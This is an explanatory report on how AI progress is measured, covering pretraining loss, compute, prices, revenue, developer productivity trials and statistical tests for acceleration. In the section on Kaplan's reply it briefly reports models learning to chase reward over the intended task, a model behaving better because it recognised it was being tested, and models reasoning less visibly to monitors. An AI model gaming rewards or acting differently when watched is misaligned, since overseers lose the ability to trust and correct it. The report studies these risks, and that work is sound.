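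Most of the improvement was recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of data from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At those rates, loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the almost four years before.

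The size of this acceleration is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. The choice of test data may also contribute to the apparent acceleration. Raschka thinks some gains in pretraining may come from working out how much code to include in the training data. A model that trains on more code should get better at predicting OpenAI's code, even if it improves much less on other kinds of text.

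Anthropic's record shows a smaller change. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's publication, gives a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year in the first period and 0.031 a year in the second, which is less than twice as fast. This probably overstates the change somewhat, because the last model is dated by when Anthropic had it and the others by their release.

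If capability followed loss closely, a sevenfold acceleration in loss at OpenAI should show up on the ECI. According to 机器之心, METR's analysis puts the acceleration in loss at four to ten times but finds no comparable acceleration in the index. Mowshowitz points out that earlier, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, loss hardly changed in almost three years, while the index rose from 126 to 152 in Epoch AI's data. So equal steps in loss have not meant equal steps in capability. Loss measures compression exactly, but we still don't know the curve that links compression to capability.

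This matters for Pachocki's main proposal, that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to train past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November, so at the recent rate the company would reach that range in two and a half to four months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

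### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomes OpenAI's openness and calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He would also keep loss as an early warning, since developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

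The first is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in later training. The table shows his examples, with scores on Anthropic's AECI. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores for the same models, from before Epoch changed its statistical method. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
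|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

The three Claude models had almost identical losses, but the last scored more than ten points above the first. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 AECI points above GPT-4o with a loss only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. The public scores show the same pattern, and Epoch AI's ranges for o3 and GPT-4.5 don't overlap, so o3's higher score is unlikely to be due to chance.

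These examples assume that the index is the better measure of capability, and a different mix of benchmarks could reduce the lead of reasoning models such as o3. But it would be hard to explain away 22 points this way, and few people who used both models would say that o3 was no more capable than GPT-4o.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much AI progress doesn't show up in training loss. It covers open-weight reasoning models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the ECI still rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other training data. If the result also held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doesn't know whether it would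 hold, particularly if a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into later training.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer can make the loss look worse without making the final model any weaker. Developers normally make smaller updates to the model near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could delay this step. They could also train the model towards a goal other than predicting the next token, or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text with a Z in it, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. They think auditors would notice a trick that crude, but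 worry about subtler ones and about honest changes in training methods that have the same effect.

Kaplan argues that raising the loss would cost a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. To get a lower score on a capability index, the company would have to make a worse product or misreport its results, and auditors could catch misreporting more easily. For a model the company doesn't release, this requires outside evaluators with access, which both companies have promised. The problem is also much smaller when loss is used as a historical record, because OpenAI had no limit to stay under when it trained the models on its chart.

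The third drawback is that companies under a limit could pretrain smaller, cheaper models and compensate with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a reward mistake in even one can teach a model to chase the score at the expense of the intended task. As preliminary evidence, Kaplan compares four models that went through later training at about the same time. The larger and stronger the pretrained model, the less misaligned behaviour an automated audit found, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

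That is weak evidence because there are only four models, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was the most aware that it was being tested, which could have made it behave better. Falling loss also carries a risk, since it lets models do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. Kaplan responds that the models doing the monitoring can improve too. He proposes combining loss with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues agree that a limit on loss would be incomplete, but think it would be better than nothing.

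### Why Claude's loss is not comparable with GPT's

Claude 1 and GPT-4 both came out in March 2023, with losses of 0.313 and about 0.91. The gap doesn't mean that Claude 1 was far better at predicting text, because loss is an average per token and each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

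Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 60. If one company splits the passage into 60 tokens and the other splits it into 120, their losses per token will be 1 and 0.5. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to use the same test text, because some kinds of text are more predictable than others for any model, and a model trained on a lot of a company's code will predict more of that code easily. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. It would have to stay secret, or companies could train later models on it.

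The same problem can arise within a single company. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that the company adopted with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the chart would understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

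### Training compute

Compute is easier to compare, since an arithmetic operation is the same at every company. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per active parameter (a number inside the model that it uses to process a given token) per token of training text, so a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of text needs about 10²⁶ operations. Compute is also measured on a ratio scale, and for years bigger training runs tended to produce better models.

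GPT-5 broke that pattern. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 150 on the public ECI, compared with about 137 for GPT-4.5, so compute ranks these two models in the wrong order, just as loss does with o3 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI had found it could improve models faster by expanding their later training than their pretraining. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary, because later training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total budget.

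Kaplan's article suggests that compute has become a poor guide more generally. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. backslashN (2026) adds in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic has confirmed that this total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest ones, such as Fable, may have needed more. Outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, so any analysis that ranked the models by those estimates relied partly on guesses.

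### Effective compute

Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than bigger training runs have. Researchers take this into account with effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen since some starting date. Using their combined benchmark scale, Ho and colleagues estimated that it rises about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The table shows what would happen to a training run of 10²⁶ operations if that rate continued.

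| Years later | Efficiency | Operations needed for the original capability | Effective compute of a new 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 36 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 216 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

A company could thus keep its training runs the same size for three years and still increase its effective compute about 200-fold. Kaplan suggests that a developer could even stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and for generating training data, neither of which is counted in the final run's total.

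Effective compute is a better guide to capability than raw compute, but it can't replace the other measures, because nobody can calculate efficiency without first deciding which models are equally capable. The later training that turned GPT-4o into o3 adds almost nothing to efficiency if researchers judge capability by pretraining loss, but a great deal if they use a benchmark index. An index-based estimate also counts any training aimed at the benchmarks as an improvement in efficiency, and it requires accurate compute figures. If outsiders overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the yearly rate would be unaffected, but if they overestimated it more for newer models, efficiency has risen faster than the estimated sixfold a year.

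A more immediate problem is that models can fall below the compute thresholds that laws use to decide which models need safety rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which most of the year's Claude models did not reach. Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵. If efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, in about 15 months developers will be able to use 10²⁵ operations to match the capability that now takes 10²⁶.

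## Do prices, revenue and productivity measure progress better?

Loss and compute have exact units, but few people outside an AI company have any reason to care about them. Dollars and hours are just as exact, and everyone knows what they are worth. A rise in the best ECI score from 150 to 174 needs explaining, whereas anyone can understand that a job that used to cost $100 now costs $10, or that one that used to take a week now takes a morning. Money and time are also on ratio scales, so "half the price" has a definite meaning. Economic measures are also relevant because most predictions that AI will transform the world, hopeful or fearful, imply large economic changes.

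These reasons make economic measures the least bad option, but they are still flawed. What a customer will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, which may have little to do with how much the model improved. For example, a bank might pay a lot for a slight gain in reliability if it no longer has to check every answer, while a large gain can earn nothing for years if nobody builds a product around it. Sales also depend on competition and on how long investors will cover losses. Prices are also hard to track when the product keeps changing.

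### What a fixed score costs

To track the price of AI, researchers choose a benchmark and a score, then look for the cheapest way to reach that score at each date. A model's cost per question is its price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses, so a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it reasons at length. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks costs on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost after a year is 0.53⁴, or 8%, of what it was, roughly a 13-fold fall.

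Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, illustrate the fall in prices with the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, this required an OpenAI reasoning model that cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost fell more than 700-fold, or at least 80-fold a year, far above the average. The cost of reaching a given score generally falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

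The average rate therefore depends on how many newly reached scores the researchers include. It also depends on the subject. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 24.5-fold a year for MATH 500 but only 3.2-fold for AIME 2024, although both are sets of competition mathematics problems.

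All these figures depend on the assumption that two models with the same score are equally good, so they have the same faults as the benchmarks. If a small, cheap model was trained on the test questions, it can match a large model's score without matching its ability. The price of reaching that score then falls much faster than the price of getting that ability. Broader benchmarks would reduce this problem, but someone would still have to choose them.

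A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies make losses, so prices may be falling partly because investors are subsidising customers. But a subsidy can explain only a limited part of the trend. Selling at a tenth of cost would lower the price tenfold only once, and prices fall by more than that in a single year.

The other reader argued that the price of finished work must be falling much more slowly, because it includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking. If a job needs $1 of computing and $20 of human review, a 13-fold fall in the price of computing lowers the total from $21 to about $20.08. Cost-per-score figures are most useful to someone who already uses a model for a task and wants to know how soon it will be cheaper. They can't show how fast the best models are improving, because nobody could have bought the best models' level of ability a year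 earlier.

### Adjusting the price for quality

Official price statistics have the same problem with computers and software. The simplest solution is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each product while it is on sale. This works badly for AI because companies seldom change the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, so the index does not fall.

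A hedonic index estimates what buyers pay for quality and removes it from the price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses the formula

log(price) = *α* + *βθ* + *δ*ₜ

where *θ* is a model's capability, estimated from benchmark scores in much the same way as the ECI. The slope *β* measures how much more expensive models become as capability rises, *α* is a constant, and *δ*ₜ is the general price level in month *t* for models of equal capability. If *δ* falls, the same capability has become cheaper.

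For example, a market might have two models, one with a capability of 1 that costs $5 per million tokens and one with a capability of 2 that costs $10. A year later, developers have replaced them with models of capability 2 and 3, again at $5 and $10. The average price hasn't changed, but a model with a capability of 2 now costs half as much, and the hedonic index falls by half.

Zhu applied both methods to 21,024 listed prices. From January 2025 to July 2026 the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average listed price rose slightly, so the hedonic index fell entirely because the models on sale were better. Half of that decline came in two months of 2025 when new models joined the market, and the index didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026.

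Zhu tested the study's capability scale, which uses ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Six of the ten behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because of contamination. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price. The estimate shrank from 59% to 32% when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, and from 40% to 29% under the study's main method, which allows for error in those estimates. The smaller change could be due to chance. Measuring progress by price can therefore depend on the same uncertain gaps between models as the indices that prices were supposed to replace.

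*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted prices fall about 70% a year, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. Roodman's 13-fold fall is equivalent to 92% a year. The estimates differ partly because Roodman follows only the cheapest way to reach each score and counts the tokens it takes, whereas Zhu's index covers models across the whole market and measures their price per token. Zhu also tried to calculate a price per completed task, but couldn't tell whether it was rising or falling, mainly because the data on how many tokens each model uses came from a single measurement in summer 2026.

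### What revenue adds

A company can't raise its revenue by memorising test questions. Customers use the models they pay for in their own work and judge them by their own standards, and many would stop paying if the models were useless. By this measure AI has advanced a great deal. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, 13 times higher than a year before.

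The pace of that growth is a poor guide to how fast the models improve. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. That slowdown doesn't show that Claude improved only a third as fast in the third quarter as in the second.

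The totals also depend on an accounting choice. If a customer buys access to an AI company's model through a partner for $100 and the partner keeps $30, the AI company could count the sale as $100 or as $70. Totals from companies that use different rules therefore aren't directly comparable. A company that always uses the same rule will still show roughly the right growth rate, provided that partners' share of sales stays the same. But if a chart switches from the $70 figure to the $100 figure, the switch alone will appear as 43% growth.

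Revenue also reflects how a model compares with its rivals. Zhang and colleagues measured this using weekly sales on OpenRouter. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year, although the model hadn't changed. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. But the typical model still on sale after a year earned almost as many dollars as before, because the market had grown about twelvefold. OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than large companies with long contracts, so market share probably falls more slowly elsewhere.

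Adding up the industry's revenue removes the effect of customers switching between rivals, but the total still rises when more people sign up for the same models. Revenue is good evidence of how much customers value AI at current prices and how much money companies have to spend on the next models. It doesn't show whether spending rose because the models improved or because customers found more uses for the same models.

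### Timing people with and without AI

Productivity comes closer to what most people want to know, which is how much more work someone can do with AI. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be misleading, because keen users may have been faster to begin with. METR avoided this problem in a trial that ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The two sets of tasks should therefore have been equally hard on average.

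The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster, as Kwa (2026) recalls in a later analysis for METR. The trial showed that the AI tools of early 2025 could slow down skilled developers who knew their code well, and that the developers couldn't tell.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

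| Trial | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks AI probably did speed these developers up, and by more than the averages suggest. Many developers had come to dislike working without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

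For example, suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, so AI halves the working time. If the developer holds back the two long tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Other problems arose during the work. Some developers ran an AI agent on one task while doing another, so they couldn't easily tell how long either had taken. Some left tasks unfinished if they weren't allowed to use AI. Others said the quality of their work differed depending on whether AI was allowed, which a comparison of times doesn't capture. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. Its calculations deliberately favour high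 values, to explore how large the effect of selection could be, but they can't account for tasks that nobody submitted.

Between Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, the time horizon rose about fivefold. Over roughly the same period, the measured effect on the returning developers went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% time saving, though the second figure is uncertain. The fivefold rise in the horizon clearly didn't make them five times as productive. The trials show whether certain people worked faster on certain tasks with the tools of the time. They are much less useful for tracking progress from year to year, because as the tools improve, it gets harder to find people who will work without them.

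METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, in which developers would be more likely to accept the rules. It could also give every developer the same tasks, which would stop them from choosing what to submit. But they wouldn't know the code as well as their own, and the researchers would again be choosing the tasks.

### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys are much easier to run than trials, and AI companies can use them to ask about models that nobody outside the company has seen. In March 2026, the median respondent to an Anthropic staff survey estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. An earlier survey, for Claude Opus 4.6, had only sixteen respondents, who estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%. In February, around when that model came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated the total speed-up from coding models at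 perhaps 15% to 20%.

These numbers don't necessarily contradict each other, because people can mean different things by a speed-up. An engineer may mean that today's tasks would take four times as long without AI. But without AI the engineer wouldn't do many of those tasks, such as building an elaborate chart for a minor check, so the extra output is worth less than the time it would have taken by hand. A fourfold gain in the value of someone's work would be a much stronger claim. A fourfold gain in the whole company's progress would be stronger still, because the parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up limit its pace. If AI makes half of a job four times as fast and doesn't change the rest, the job takes 62.5% as long, which makes it 1.6 times as fast.

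People also tend to remember the tasks that AI transformed and forget the ones it didn't. Staff at an AI company have more reason than most to believe in their product. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, a reported factor of four would really be a little under three. There is no reason to expect exactly the same error, though, since Anthropic's staff have far more experience with AI and much better models.

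Kwa tried to avoid opinions by starting from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa uses a standard economic formula:

gain in research output = *M*^*β*

Here *M* is the growth in code and *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code grew eightfold and coding took half their time, each researcher's output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This result changes little under different assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it couldn't substitute at all, researchers would have had no use for eight times as much code. They would have moved time from coding to the other half of their job, and the output of each half could at most have doubled.

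The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold growth is only about 4.4-fold, and the formula gives a gain of 2.1. Researchers may also write code they barely need because writing it has become easy or fun. Kwa's best guess is a factor of about 2.5 for individual researchers, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The pace of Anthropic's overall research also depends on computing power, and the company said in April that AI was still "well short of" doubling it.

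### Why adoption and jobs lag behind

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts generative AI adoption at nearly 53% and finds that it reached mass use faster than the personal computer or the internet. These figures show how widely people use AI, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may count the same as someone who runs a dozen agents all day. Adoption figures would also level off once nearly everyone used AI, even if the models kept improving.

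Employment responds more slowly still. A firm has to find out which tasks a model does reliably, connect it to its own systems, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. It may then stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone. Cheaper work can also create more demand. If AI halves the hours needed to write a program and customers order three times as many programs, total programming hours rise by half. Employment can therefore stay stable while AI ability increases greatly, and a fall in employment could come from a recession. Job statistics can eventually show whether AI has changed people's lives, but they are a poor way to date a change in the models. If firms take three years to reorganise around the models of 2026, the effect will appear in the figures for 2029.

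## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

Economic figures respond too slowly to show when models began to improve faster. The claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 rests mainly on Epoch AI's ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and on METR's time horizon. On both measures, the best models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before. The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers estimate a rate of progress from scattered scores, and on what else changed that year.

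### From scores to a speed

To estimate how fast AI is improving, researchers decide which models to count, plot each one's score against its release date, and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is the rate of improvement, measured in points a year for the ECI. For the time horizon, researchers plot the logarithm, so the slope gives doublings a year. To look for acceleration, they compare the slopes for an earlier and a later period.

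A change in speed is much harder to see than a rise in level. Suppose three frontier models come out a year apart and score 120, 128 and 143 on the ECI, and each score has an independent error of about 2 points. The total rise of 23 points has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8. It is eight times its standard error, so the last model is certainly better than the first. The change in speed is

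(143 − 128) − (128 − 120) = 7 points a year

Both rates depend on the middle score, so its error counts twice, and the standard error of the difference between them is √(2² + 4² + 2²), or 4.9. The difference between 8 and 15 points a year is only 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

A change in the rate of progress is much easier to detect over a longer period. If the same three models had come out two years apart and still improved by 8 and then 15 points a year, the errors would be spread over twice the time, and the difference between the two rates would be 2.9 standard errors. If they had come out six months apart, it would be 0.7. Showing that AI has sped up in the past half-year therefore requires either very precise scores or a very large change.

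More models help too. With eight evenly spaced models in each of two two-year periods, the same difference comes to about 4.6 standard errors. That assumes the errors are independent, but models from the same period are mostly tested on the same benchmarks. If those benchmarks overstate the capability of that period's models, adding more models from the period won't reduce that error.

### Which models count, and when they come out

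Most studies count a model only if it beat every earlier one. This rule favours lucky scores. If two equally good models are tested and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the higher score will on average be 1.1 points too high. With ten such models, the highest score will on average be about 3.1 points too high. So if the number of companies near the frontier grew from two to ten, the measured frontier would rise by about two points even if nobody had built a better model.

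A change in release timing can also look like a change in the pace of progress. For example, a company's best internal model might improve by 12 points every year and reach the public nine months later. If competition cuts that delay to three months over the course of a year, the public sees eighteen months of progress in twelve, and the best public model improves by 18 points instead of 12. The effect can't last, because the delay can't fall below zero, but one year of it is enough to look like an acceleration in a short record.

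METR's record is also incomplete, as METR warns on its results page, because it can't test all of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. When a record-setting model is missing, the next one tested seems to make a bigger leap than it did.

### Where the line starts

The answer depends heavily on the starting date chosen. The table gives METR's doubling times for its original tasks and for the larger set it adopted in January 2026.

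| Models from | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | Growth a year at the version 1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth is faster the later the trend line starts, as we would expect if progress had sped up. But a later start also leaves fewer models to fit. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024. Its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR moved to version 1.1, which added tasks, changed the testing software and covered fewer models.

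Kwa and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2025. OpenAI's o3 was so far above the trend since 2019 that, if the trend hadn't changed, the probability of a model being that far above it by chance was about 0.6%. They cautiously concluded that growth may have been faster in 2024 and early 2025.

The ECI's growth estimates also depend on which models are included. Ho and colleagues normally leave out models from before 2023 because they have few scores for them. When they included those models, average growth fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year on their scale, and the speed-up they found in 2024 shrank from a factor of 1.95 to about 1.7.

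### The bend of April 2024

The most quoted figure comes from Epoch AI, which looked for a change in the ECI's growth rate using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. It fitted two connected straight lines, trying 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. In METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

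A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, and if the bend can go anywhere, some date will usually look good. Epoch AI therefore used two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, that penalise a curve for each extra parameter. AIC favoured the bent line by 13.5 to 1, and BIC by 5.7 to 1. Both figures are probably too high, because they count the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, though searching through thousands of dates gives the curve more freedom than that. Basic AIC also penalises complicated curves too little when there are few data points, and the usual correction for seventeen points reduces 13.5 to about 4.

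Epoch AI also redrew its data at random 2,000 times, and the bent line won about 90% of the time by AIC and 80% by BIC. The 90% ranges from this kind of resampling are wide:

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the bend | 6 points a year | 11 points a year |
| Growth after the bend | 13 points a year | 18 points a year |
| Speed-up | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| Date of the bend | March 2023 | August 2024 |

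That is fairly good evidence that the ECI's frontier rose faster in the later years. But we can't tell from it whether the speed rose by a third or tripled, and the month in the headline could easily be wrong by half a year or more. The date of the bend in METR's trend is just as uncertain. The online post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* fitted a broken line to METR's data, and in a discussion of the post, one commenter judged from the plot that the break could safely be placed as late as mid-2024.

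Ho and colleagues also found a bend in April 2024. But several of them work at Epoch AI and they used largely the same scores, so their result is a check on the calculation and adds little new evidence.

### How soon could anyone notice?

If AI progress suddenly doubled in speed, governments and companies would want to know within months. Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale could detect such a change by simulating a world in which capability rises steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, while benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, and each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one bend to the frontier. They counted a speed-up as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded a set multiple of the slope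 before it.

With moderate noise, the researchers detected a doubling in the pace of progress two to three months after it began, provided that every model sped up. Noise made the most difference, and raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long. The size of the speed-up hardly mattered, which surprised the researchers, since a fourfold acceleration ought to be much easier to spot than a twofold one. The most likely reason is that the detection rule is too easy to trigger, because a few high scores over two or three months can produce a steep slope whatever the true pace.

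In simulations with no speed-up, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the settings. Suppose the speed of progress really doubles in one of every five periods checked, and the method detects every doubling. Over a hundred periods, it would raise 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method as a prompt to look further, alongside other evidence.

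The simulation is also an easier test than real data. It generates scores from the same S-shaped curve that the method assumes, gives every model a single ability, and makes benchmarks harder on a schedule unrelated to the models. It also assumes bell-shaped errors, but when the researchers checked this on real scores, three of four statistical tests rejected it. These assumptions are least safe when new kinds of benchmarks and models appear, as they would during a real speed-up.

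When applied to the real history, the method gave a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. But the evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is stronger than an early alarm would be, because it includes models released over well more than a year afterwards.

### Eight curves on four measures

The first Epoch AI analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one. A smooth curve that keeps getting steeper would also fit the data better than a straight line, but it would imply something quite different about future progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves. In their formulas, *t* is time and the other letters are numbers fitted to the data.

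| Curve | Form | What happens to the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Never changes |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Level and speed both change with the new type of model |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one break | Changes once, if at all |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
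| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)ᵖ, with *p* above 1 | Rises at a pace that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*eᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

Epoch AI fitted these to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that Epoch built from answers to individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML.

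A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off date, predicted the results of later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main test was the average error over the next six months. The earliest cut-off was January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

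It also varied which models counted. One version used record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third took the best score available on each day. The fourth did the same but let the score rise gradually between records, so that a burst of releases wouldn't by itself look like faster progress. All four versions gave the same broad conclusions.

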